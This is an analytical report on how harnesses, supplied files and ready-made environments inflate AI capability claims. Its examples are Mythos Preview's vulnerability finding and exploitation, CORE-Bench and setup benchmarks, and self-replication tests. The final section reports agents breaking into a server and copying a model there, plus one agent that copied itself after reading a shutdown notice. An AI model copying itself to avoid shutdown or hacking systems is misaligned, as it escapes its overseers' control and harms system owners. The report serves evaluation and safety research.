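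Carlini and colleagues put the agent in a sealed-off environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a short prompt to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Many copies of the agent then worked in parallel, each concentrating on a different file, starting with the most promising. The agents could run the program to test their suspicions. Another copy of the model then checked each report and discarded the trivial ones.

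This search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The whole search cost just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that figure is less useful because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

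None of this help included the location of a flaw. Anyone can download the source code of OpenBSD or FFmpeg, and the model itself ranked the files. An attacker with enough money could build the same harness around the same model. So the help doesn't defeat the claim that Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in open-source software, but a complete statement of that claim should mention the thousand runs.

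Outsiders could check only a small part of the evidence at first. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious flaws, but withheld the details of over 99% because the software's makers had not yet patched them. They had professional reviewers check 198 of the model's reports by hand, and the reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

Anthropic also ran its models against about a thousand open-source projects without naming a flaw, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-grade scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third grade once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Because both models worked under the same set-up, this is good evidence that the combined ability to find and exploit flaws improved, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding them.

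### The Firefox test

Anthropic's most striking success rate came from a test that supplied the flaws. Opus 4.6 had previously found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic sorted the resulting crashes into 50 categories and gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each, 250 in all. The model built a working exploit in 181 attempts (72%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had managed two exploits in several hundred earlier attempts.

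The test supplied the crashes, so it cannot show whether Mythos Preview would have found the flaws on its own. This matters less for a claim about what an attacker could do, because an older and weaker model had already found the flaws. An attacker with access to both models could have used the older one to find them.

The missing defences are a bigger problem. The agent attacked the engine inside a program that imitated one of Firefox's processes but lacked the browser's process sandbox and some of its other protections. In a real browser, an attacker who had taken over the engine would still have to escape the sandbox. The 72% success rate therefore covers one stage of an attack on Firefox.

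Anthropic had other evidence about the later stages. Carlini and colleagues describe a case in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This shows that the model can sometimes carry out a complete attack, but not how often. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitBench, which leaves V8's defences on, Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of 41 flaws over several attempts. That process is only part of the browser, roughly equivalent to a single tab, so this result also falls short of a complete attack.

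### AISLE's test of small models

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* challenged the idea that this work needed a model like Mythos Preview. Fort, who wrote it, founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He took flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them free to download. Each model got a single request, with no tools and no chance to run anything.

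All eight models identified a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, which Anthropic had featured prominently in its announcement. One of these models uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight explained it fully, another explained part of it, and one classified the code as sound.

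Fort argues that finding flaws in practice involves several separate jobs: scanning a large body of code, recognising a flaw in the right piece, filtering out false alarms, and writing a patch. On this view, small models can already do much of the recognition, and the advantage comes from the system that brings the right code to them. Anthropic's harness partly supports this argument, because it divides the code into files and filters the reports afterwards.

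But Fort's models had much more help than Mythos Preview. They received the one function that contained the flaw, an explanation of its role, and sometimes a hint about what kind of behaviour to consider. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The results support the claim that a small model can often recognise a serious flaw when shown the right code, but not the stronger claim, which some readers drew from them, that it could have found what Mythos Preview found.

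### The search and the false alarms

Critics objected that isolating the code removed the need to search for it. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells security software, tested this by giving five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, either the whole file containing a flaw or only the relevant function. It ran each model eight times on each version.

Isolating the flawed function clearly removed a large part of the work. Given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in one of 40 attempts for the OpenBSD flaw and two of 40 for the FreeBSD one. Given only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked in every attempt. They also identified at least part of the OpenBSD flaw every time, though Opus 4.6 explained it fully only once and GPT-5.4 never did.

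Semgrep's summary overstates these results by saying that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". Several models recognised the FreeBSD flaw when given only the function. Vidoc Security, another security company, reports better results from public models. In its tests, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for under $30 per file scanned. Differences in prompts, budgets and scoring could explain why the two studies disagree, but in both, the evaluators had already chosen the file.

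Testing a model only on isolated, flawed code also hides false alarms, because a model can get full marks by calling everything flawed. After Fort's article appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the check on more models and published the results. Six of them examined the patched function three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

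A perfect detection rate means little under these conditions. The smallest model reported a flaw in all three runs on the vulnerable function and in all three on the patched one. Since its answer was the same for both versions, its reports were no evidence that the function had a flaw.

False alarms matter more as the search gets larger. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one has a serious flaw. A model that always flags the flawed function, but also flags 10% of the sound ones, will produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the one real finding, and someone has to check them all. An evaluator who gives the model only the flawed function removes the other 9,999, and with them most of the work of finding the flaw.

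### AISLE's reply

AISLE replied with a test in which nobody selected which files the model would see. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model, asks it for flaws, and then has it review its own findings several times. Fort ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. He sorted the hundreds of findings by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with AI coding assistants. Several were real. FreeBSD's developers confirmed some of them, and its security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. All of AISLE's experiments for the article cost less than $100.

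This is much better evidence than the results on isolated functions. It shows that a cheap model in a suitable harness can find previously unknown bugs in a large, heavily reviewed program. It doesn't show that the bugs are as serious as those Anthropic publicised, and the final selection relied on further review by people and other AI tools.

Fort also tested whether the scanner could rediscover the FreeBSD flaw described in Anthropic's announcement. Six models each scanned the vulnerable file three times, and they found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the patched file, they correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs. The repeated reviews apparently removed most of the false alarms about this flaw.

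For this part of the test, Fort had again chosen the file. Fort argues that this makes no difference, because the scanner treats each file separately and would produce the same result for it in a full scan. That is correct for detection, but in a full scan the finding would also have to be selected from hundreds as one of the 30 to 40 that someone examines closely. Fort also did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, the harder of the two, in this way.

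An independent test shows how much the presence of other files can matter. In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw, using two models that can run on an ordinary gaming computer. The larger model produced 30 findings. The researcher read them all and found one real defect, which was not the flaw from Anthropic's announcement. The smaller model produced 21 findings and left the flaw among 47 uncertain cases.

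Repeated runs showed that the initial misses were partly bad luck. The larger model found the flaw in all 17 repeated scans of the vulnerable file, and the finding survived the smaller model's review stage in 11 of 14 runs. The false alarms were more persistent. The researcher reduced the 30 findings to five by adding a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. Since the model had not changed, this supports Fort's point about the importance of the system.

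A later article by Fort, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, compares AISLE's full commercial system with Mythos Preview. Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-day flaws, but not at writing exploits or at general reasoning. The evidence is a count of flaws that the software's maintainers confirmed and credited. In FreeBSD, Anthropic and AISLE were each credited with three. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE was credited with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

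These flaws are real, and nobody had pointed AISLE's system to them in advance, so the count supports AISLE's claim that an organisation can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. But it isn't a controlled comparison, and it can't show which system would find more with the same budget. AISLE had been scanning such projects since mid-2025, neither company's total spending on each project is public, and Anthropic may also have had findings that were still confidential. The count also doesn't show that a small model can find serious flaws alone.

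### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about the two abilities. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons rated the two models about equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

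Many of these benchmarks name the flaw, but this doesn't undermine Epoch AI's conclusion about exploitation, because finding the flaw is not part of the ability it was measuring. The same scores would be poor evidence that Mythos Preview had become better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found no source-code benchmark for finding flaws on which scores could still rise. The closest was an Anthropic test in which models have to find a flaw and then exploit it as far as they can. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

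Epoch AI therefore looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations were disclosing. The number exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, as Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the effort. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending, so the increase reflects the combined effect of the model and the money.

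The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, point the other way. Several AI tools had already examined its code, and a scan with Mythos Preview produced five reports, only one of which identified a real flaw, a minor one. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good at finding flaws. Those tools may have left little for Mythos Preview to find, but the scan had not found every remaining flaw, since AISLE's system later found six more.

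Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. A later test, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, gives some support to this caution. It covered one type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records, and Mythos came 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. However, Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product designed to look for many types of flaw at once.

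The clearest advantage Epoch AI saw in Mythos Preview's search for flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Its skill at exploitation probably helps, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Fewer false alarms save reviewers a great deal of time, but a test that supplies only flawed code cannot measure how often a model raises them.

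## How much do tools, installed software and tidy files raise scores?

Tools, installed software and well-organised files spare an agent work at which many agents have failed, though they don't give it the answer. The best evidence of how much they matter comes from ordinary programming and research tasks that several groups have run with and without a particular kind of help.

### Three levels of help on the same papers

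*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. It covers 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. Each paper has questions that an agent can answer by running the code, such as how accurate a trained model was. The three difficulty levels use the same questions but give the agent different amounts of help.

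At the Easy level, the agent gets the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the right figure in it. At the Medium level, it gets a Dockerfile and instructions for running it. A program called Docker uses this file to build a sealed environment with the right software. At the Hard level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to install everything and work out which command to run.

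Siegel and colleagues tested GPT-4o in two harnesses, on 45 papers that they had set aside for the purpose:

| Level | What the agent receives | CORE-Agent | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Output of a finished run | 60.0% | 35.6% |
| Medium | Dockerfile and instructions | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Hard | Code, data and README | 21.5% | 6.7% |

With CORE-Agent, GPT-4o's score fell by only about two percentage points when a Dockerfile replaced the finished output, but by another 36 when the Dockerfile was taken away. Having the software ready therefore helped GPT-4o far more than having the results ready. The 36 points also include the difficulty of finding the right command, but installation was clearly a large part of the problem. Agents often kept trying to install the same library until they reached the spending limit. Raising that limit from $4 to $10 per task lifted GPT-4o's score on a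 separate set of papers only from 26% to 31%.

The harness also made a large difference. Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Agent in a few days by adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness. They added a check that the agent had submitted its answers in the right format, and hints such as to install the required packages before running any code. These changes more than tripled GPT-4o's score at the Hard level. They helped a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, even more at the Easy level, where its score rose from 8.9% to 44.4%.

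Even the Hard level gives the agent some help, because Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose results they could reproduce themselves, with a fairly simple command and in under 45 minutes. They took the papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code along with everything needed to run it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this selection as biased towards projects that are already reproducible. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues reviewed, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. A high score on CORE-Bench therefore shows that an agent can reproduce results already known to be reproducible, but not whether it would recognise a paper whose results can't be reproduced.

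### The same tasks in another harness

In December 2025, CORE-Bench's developers declared the benchmark's Hard level solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A week earlier, they had reported a score of 42% for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, using a newer version of the CORE-Agent harness. The main change was the switch to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which security researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model.

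| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Correcting grading errors then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The better harness also cost less. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a total of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, compared with at least $153 for the runs that scored 42%.

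Opus 4.1 solved four fewer of the 45 tasks with Claude Code, which could be chance, but the 16-task gain for Opus 4.5 is much harder to explain that way. The developers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

Later results complicate both explanations, because the better harness depended on the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a corrected, 39-task version of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code.

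The logs show part of the reason. GPT-5.4 tried to read the answer from an image of a graph in 56% of its runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. This usually worked after the code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the original code. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other harnesses had 45 minutes, so time doesn't explain the difference. Even a software update could matter, since GPT-5.1 did about 40% better in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one.

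Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of the model and the harness are "not cleanly separable". A single figure for how much a harness adds to scores would therefore be misleading without the name of the model tested.

### Leftover files and broken links

Files can accidentally make a task easier. Nadgir and colleagues found that in 20 of the original 45 Hard tasks, an agent could get the answer from files that were already in the repository. In one case, it could count the table rows that had a certain value, without reproducing anything. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to use these shortcuts, so the problem became obvious only once agents were good at the test.

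Removing the shortcuts did not lower scores much. On the corrected benchmark, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. Two agents scored 100% on a new set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Leftover answers therefore don't explain the high scores of current agents, although they would have made an earlier success hard to interpret.

Untidy files can lower scores. In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist, so the agent found an empty input folder. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted the wrong figure. Opus 4.6, in the same harness, noticed that its links were wrong and repaired them. Fixing the links beforehand would have hidden this difference, but a person reproducing the paper would not normally have to repair them.

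Written guidance about a project seems to matter less, at least for ordinary programming. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two leading agents on 17 real tasks, varying how they were given a file explaining the project. Over 288 runs, this made no measurable difference to success rates, although the study was too small to rule out effects of up to 10 or 15 points. The agents mostly failed because they could not write the right code, which the file could not fix. Information mattered much more in Wiedmann and colleagues' scientific tasks, which depended on specialist knowledge.

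### Making the agent build its own environment

Some benchmarks test installation directly. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) argues that most tests of programming agents are flawed because every required package is already installed. Its 93 tasks start from a bare Linux machine. The agent has to install packages, resolve version conflicts, set up databases or start background services, and a fixed command then checks whether the result works. The OpenHands agent completed 38.9–57.4% of the software project setup tasks and 20.0–53.3% of the database tasks, depending on the model.

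Current agents do much better. Li, Lu and colleagues (*HerAgent*, 2026) built a harness specifically for installation, which divides the work into stages, checks each one and returns to the last good stage when something goes wrong. With GPT-5.4, it set up 90.7% of SetupBench's 54 software projects in at least one of three attempts. The success rate in a single round was 68.5–75.9%, which is the better figure for a claim about an agent that gets one attempt.

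Li and colleagues also changed parts of the harness while keeping GPT-5.4 as the model. The weaker versions scored between 25.9% and 77.8%. In the lowest-scoring version, the model repaired problems on the live machine, but the harness did not add the repairs to the final installation script. The software often worked at first, then failed when the evaluators ran the script on a clean machine.

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) contains 329 Python projects and 665 Java or Kotlin projects, and deliberately leaves out easy ones. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, set up 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the others. The researchers had first removed every project that a simple script could install, which was 62 in Python and 309 in Java or Kotlin. If the agent could have installed those too, its success rates would have been about 21% and 52%. The researchers also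 supplied a basic machine with common tools and left out projects that already came with Docker files. The low scores therefore reflect performance on hard projects rather than typical ones.

It is also difficult to tell whether an installation has worked. For Python, EnvBench's scorer reads the code and checks whether any required package appears to be missing. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a finding that 90% of projects passed this check, but only 38% passed when a program tried to load the packages. It also reports that 102 of 181 failures in another benchmark occurred because the agent stopped too early, after checks that did not fully test what it had to do. A ready-made environment therefore spares an agent from both installing the software and deciding when the installation is finished.

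Specialised installation harnesses don't always keep their advantage on other tests. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SetupX*, gave their agent a library of repairs that had worked on earlier projects. It set up 92% of 100 Python projects taken from EnvBench, compared with 73% for Claude Code using the same model. But in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), Claude Code built a working environment for 71.5% of 200 projects, 19 points more than SetupX. The two studies used different projects and measures of success, and Zhou and colleagues judged all the agents with a checking method they designed themselves.

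### When the environment arrives already built

SWE-bench is the best-known family of tests that give the agent a ready-made environment. The agent gets a real software project and a report of a problem, and must change the code to fix it. The evaluators have already installed the project and everything it needs, so the agent can run the software and its tests straight away.

Agents have often scored higher on SWE-bench than on installation benchmarks, but the difference does not measure how much the ready-made environment helps. Repairing a program and installing one are different skills. The benchmarks also use different projects and standards for success, and the published results often come from different models.

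Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) made a much better comparison in *Dockerless*, keeping the tasks, models and harness the same. They ran four models on three versions of SWE-bench, first in the prepared environments and then on a minimal Linux machine that held only the project's code. Removing the prepared environment lowered scores by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 13.9 at most. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 to 4 points.

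So most of these agents' success on SWE-bench did not depend on the ready-made environment. The agents may have fixed many problems by reading the code without running it, or they may have installed what they needed, since Zeng and colleagues let them run any command. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. The evaluators still needed a working environment to test the finished repairs, but the agents had no access to it.

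The result applies to repairing software. Agents may lose more than a few points without the environment on tasks that require running the program. On CORE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o lost 36 points without the Dockerfile, though it was also a much weaker model than GPT-5.4. The prepared environment barely affects a claim that GPT-5.4 can repair a program whose source code it has. A claim that it can also get an unfamiliar system running first would credit it with a step that SWE-bench leaves out.

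Agents can now do much of this setup work in real research. Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The papers were not limited to ones that people had already reproduced. The agent needed no human help in 19 of 25 sessions, and the researchers found it useful for setting up the environment in all 25. Sessions without the agent took about twice as long. The evaluators provided machines with general support for Python and R, but the agent still had to deal with each paper's own software.

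### Turning intentions into commands

A tool can also do a larger part of the job. Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Incalmo, a layer of software between a model and a computer network. An attacker normally has to write exact commands to scan the network, break into a machine and move on to the next. With Incalmo, the model only chooses an action, such as scanning a network or infecting a particular machine, and Incalmo turns that choice into commands and runs them. It also records what the model has discovered and shows which routes through the network might be open.

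Singer and colleagues tested how well models could attack simulated networks of several dozen machines, with and without Incalmo, a software layer that turns a model's high-level instructions into commands. The leading models of the time generally could not complete the attacks when they had to write the commands themselves. With Incalmo, they succeeded at least partly on most of the networks, and some small models did better with it than larger models did without it.

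These results show that the models could often choose a sensible next step, and that much of their difficulty was in carrying it out. They don't support a claim that the models could carry out the attacks with only a command line, because Incalmo did the work the models had been failing at. The results are more relevant to a skilled group that could build a similar layer, or to anyone who could get a copy. The layer would be less useful on a network that required a method its developers hadn't included. Newer models may also need it less, since they are much better at writing commands.

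### General and task-specific help

A command line is useful for almost any task on a computer. Other tools contain knowledge about one task, and success with them is weaker evidence of how the agent would do elsewhere.

In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, an adventure game from the 1990s in which the player explores a large world, solves puzzles and wins battles. Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, had built the harness, which read information directly from the game's memory, including the player's position and which squares the player could walk on. The harness also kept a map of the areas Gemini had explored and gave the model a tool for planning routes. This help was important because models of the time were poor at understanding the game's images and easily got lost.

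The route planner was a copy of Gemini with special instructions, so the model still planned the routes. But a person had decided that Gemini needed a route planner, and the software supplied an accurate map. Zhang also improved the harness during the first playthrough, after seeing where Gemini got stuck. Anthropic's Claude was playing a nearly identical game with less help, and Zhang warned viewers that comparing the two would not be fair.

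Finishing *Pokémon Blue* required thousands of sensible decisions, and Gemini's success supports the claim that it could do this with Zhang's harness. That success is much weaker evidence that Gemini could finish an unfamiliar game, because nobody would yet have built the map reader or learned where Gemini would get stuck. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) discuss the same difficulty in long, realistic tests in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They think evaluators should be free to remove obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, but they warn that headlines can exaggerate an agent's independence unless evaluators record each intervention. In their own test, an agent published an iPhone app with one avoidable intervention, which came after it forgot where it had stored some login details.

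ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether help is specific to a task. It consists of small games without instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. In 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, reported results for a harness that outside researchers had built around some of the public games. The harness raised a model's score from zero to almost full marks on one of those games, but on a game the harness was not built for, the same model scored zero with or without it.

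The first result would be misleading on its own because ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game, and the harness's designers had already done some of that learning. Two games are too few to show how well the harness would do across the whole test, but its success on one did not carry over to the other.

Evaluators can check other kinds of help the same way, by testing it on tasks that the people who designed the help have not seen. The hints in CORE-Agent passed a limited version of this check. Siegel and colleagues wrote the hints after studying failures on 45 papers, and the hints also improved scores on the 45 papers set aside for testing. They were specific to reproducing research, but not to particular papers. GPT-5.4 did poorly with a later version of CORE-Agent, which shows that a harness can work on new papers without suiting a new model.

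### Is the harness part of the system?

One objection is that the harness should count as part of what is being tested. People use models inside products such as Claude Code and Codex, and companies can train their models to work with these products. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to test its models in Codex at least once, so that the results reflect an interface people use. On this view, Opus 4.5's 78% in Claude Code is a better measure of its ability than its 42% in CORE-Agent.

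For a claim about Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, it would be wrong to subtract the harness's contribution as if the model had cheated. The full form of a capability claim already includes the harness in the system S, and anyone with an account can use the same combination.

Even if the harness counts as part of the system, some harnesses are harder to get than others. A criminal can download a general coding agent today, but would need time and skill to build something like Incalmo for a new kind of target. If a harness contains knowledge of one task, someone also has to supply new knowledge for the next task. Anyone making a claim about the combined system should therefore name the harness, and anyone claiming the system is dangerous should also explain how an attacker would get it.

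The objection also doesn't apply to the environment. However broadly we define the agent, it doesn't include a Dockerfile for the right paper or a folder of finished results, because the agent will not find them on the next machine. It also doesn't include a human who rewrites the harness halfway through a run, unless the claim is about a person and a model working together. In that case, the evaluator should count the person's time among the resources used.

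## Did models replicate themselves, or did the test set-up do most of the work?

People can stop a harmful program by switching off the computer it runs on, unless it has already copied itself to another one. Evaluators have therefore tested whether AI agents can copy themselves, and since December 2024 several groups have reported that they can. All of these groups gave the agents a lot of help.

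### What counts as a copy

A working copy of an agent needs the model's weights (the file that holds its parameters), the harness, and the software that runs the model. Besides moving the files, the agent has to install that software and start the model. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as creating a running, separate copy of oneself, with the same functions, on a device one can access. "Separate" means the copy would keep working if someone shut down the original.

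This definition leaves out getting into the device. Other researchers include it, so two studies can both report self-replication after testing agents on quite different tasks. The definition also covers only capability, and in nearly all of these tests the researchers told the agent to copy itself.

### The Fudan University studies

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first report, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They ran ten trials with each of two agents. The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in nine trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so in five. The copy only had to run on the same computer as the original. That computer had eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs), enough to run two copies at once. The researchers had earlier seen an agent copy itself between two computers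 on a local network, but they give success rates only for the single computer.

The task was not trivial. In three trials, the Llama agent never worked out how to replicate, for instance because it didn't realise the copy needed a running model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a conflict between programs. But a copy on the same computer hardly makes an agent harder to stop, since unplugging the computer stops both.

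In the group's second study, published in March 2025, the copy had to run in a new container, a sealed compartment that behaves like a separate computer. Both containers were still on one physical server. Of the 32 systems tested, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The agents built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of trials, and one built on Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Ten trials are too few to show that the other 21 systems can't replicate themselves, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

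Pan and colleagues divided the task into four milestones and supplied something towards each:

| Milestone | What the agent had to do | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire resources | Log in to a service that provides a container | The service's address, a valid login and a container with a GPU |
| Transfer files | Move the weights and harness to the container | A folder with all the files |
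| Install the model | Add missing software and start the model | Basic software, a start-up script and an incomplete list of what to install |
| Start the agent | Find and run the right program | The program, in the same folder |

The first milestone required much less than its name suggests, because the instruction included the login. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they provided the computing resources, and treat acquiring them as a separate ability. The third milestone required more of the agent, because the researchers had deliberately left some required packages off the list and gave no written procedure. In one trial, the agent tried several wrong ways to start the model before finding the right one by searching its own files.

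The harness also helped with planning. At every step, it prompted the model to explain the situation, identify what was missing, note what it had learned and plan three steps ahead. This routine was not specific to replication, and the agent had to copy the harness along with the model, so it makes sense to count the harness as part of the system that replicated.

### Replication in harsher conditions

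Pan and colleagues made the new container harder to use for the agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. They removed essential software, let other programs occupy the network ports that the copy needed, or left too little disk space. They report that the agent installed the missing software, stopped the other programs and deleted existing files to make room. They don't give success rates for these variants.

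These variants are useful because many agents have failed at installation. They make it less likely that success in the main test was mostly due to a tidy container. However, the agent still had a login and permission to stop programs and delete files. An ordinary account on a company's server might not have that permission, and the server's owner might well notice that services had stopped.

In another variant, the researchers did not mention replication. They told the agent to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work. After reading a notice that the system would be permanently shut down for an upgrade, the agent copied itself to another machine. This is weak evidence that an agent would replicate unprompted, since copying itself was one way to follow the instruction.

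### Why other evaluators had found less

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only some of the steps needed for replication. Pan and colleagues, who published their own harness in full, complain that the companies had not published enough detail about theirs for others to reproduce the results. They suspect that the companies' tests failed to bring out everything the models could do, because the models that succeeded at Fudan generally ranked below OpenAI's o1 on public tests.

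The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, but the Fudan results don't establish that the companies' harnesses were too weak, because the tasks also differed. One of OpenAI's tasks was to build a server that checked its users through the Bitcoin network, which the Fudan agents never had to do. To find out how much the harness mattered, someone would have to run the companies' tasks in the Fudan harness.

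The UK AI Security Institute tested the steps separately with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. The tasks cover obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, installing the model elsewhere and keeping it running. The researchers concluded in 2025 that the models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although the models passed many of the tasks and were improving quickly. The institute adds that passing every task would not guarantee that a model could replicate itself.

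The models in RepliBench did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. At Fudan, older and generally weaker models often managed to install themselves. The start-up scripts in the Fudan folder may explain part of this difference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, rates the Fudan results as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. It notes that neither study had an agent replicate through a realistic series of obstacles without human help.

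### Palisade's test

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In its test, the agent ran on one machine and a website with a security flaw ran on another. The agent had to break into the second machine by finding the flaw and using it to get login details, then copy a model and its harness there and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new model answered requests.

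The researchers gave the agent a command line, the target's address and an explicit instruction to carry out these steps. They built the target website with a single, simple flaw, but didn't tell the agent what it was. They also stored the machine's login details where a successful attacker would find them, which Air and colleagues say is rare on real websites. The target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. It had no firewall for the website, no intrusion detection and no one watching.

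| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
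| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for a claim about capability. For a claim about what someone could do with the public version of GPT-5.4, the better figure is 12 of 82 runs, or 15%. Refusals are a weaker barrier in the Qwen models because anyone can download their weights and train the refusals away.

None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself. Their weights are on their developers' servers, where the models cannot read them, so the researchers had these models copy Qwen3.5-122B instead. Air and colleagues present the results as an estimate of what freely available models will be able to do once they are as capable as Claude and GPT. The 81% therefore means Opus 4.6 could usually install another company's model on a server it had broken into. Any further spread would depend on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded much less often.

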